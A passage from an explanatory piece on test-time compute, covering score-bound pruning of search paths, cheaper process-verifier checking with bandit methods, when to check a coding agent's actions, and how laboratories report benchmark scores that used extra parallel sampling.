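where $V_{\max}$ is the best average among finished solutions. The left side assumes a perfect score of 1 on every remaining step. With H = 10 and $V_{\max}$ = 0.80, a path that averages 0.60 can reach 0.84 after four steps but only 0.76 after six, so the search drops it at that point. The search sets H from the length of the best finished solution, however, so it can still lose a good solution that needs more steps.

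Verification can stop early too. Suppose a generative PRM checks 16 solutions of ten steps four times each, which takes 640 calls. Checking every step once and then giving the three further checks only to the best four solutions takes 280. *GICA* (Amiri, V and colleagues) treats verification as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm decides after each result what to check next. The algorithm also uses the verdict on one step to update its estimates for related steps. On three mathematics benchmarks, it matched the accuracy of checking everything. It used 4.6 times fewer verifier calls than competing bandit methods and ran 4.5 times faster. Those methods already avoid some calls, so the saving over checking everything may be larger.

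For agents, the timing of checks matters as well as their number. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent solved 76.0% of tasks when its proposed actions were checked at every step, but the total cost rose to 2.32 times the original. At some steps the check made no difference or led to a worse action. Checking at regular intervals was less useful than checking only at the end of a task. The paper's system therefore uses a small trained verifier to score each action first, and generates alternatives only when the score suggests they are needed.

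### What laboratories have disclosed

Laboratories sometimes publish benchmark results that used more sampling than their customers can get. In February 2025, Anthropic reported 84.8% on GPQA for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with parallel sampling, but said in the same announcement that the released model did not offer it. The limits of 256 samples and 64,000 thinking tokens per sample allowed up to 16.4 million tokens per question, though in the company's mathematics tests the model generally stopped well before its thinking limit. Choosing answers with the trained scoring model kept improving results after majority voting had levelled off.

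Anthropic's September 2025 announcement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported the model's "high compute" result on SWE-bench Verified separately from its average single-attempt score. The single-attempt score is the better guide for a customer who asks once.

That distinction may become harder to draw. Tillman writes that training can now teach a model to make use of more agents on a task, and that outsiders do not know how much compute laboratories spend per task in training. If one request can start several agents, its pass@1 already includes parallel work. It is then fairer to compare systems by total tokens, price and delay per returned answer than by the number of candidates.
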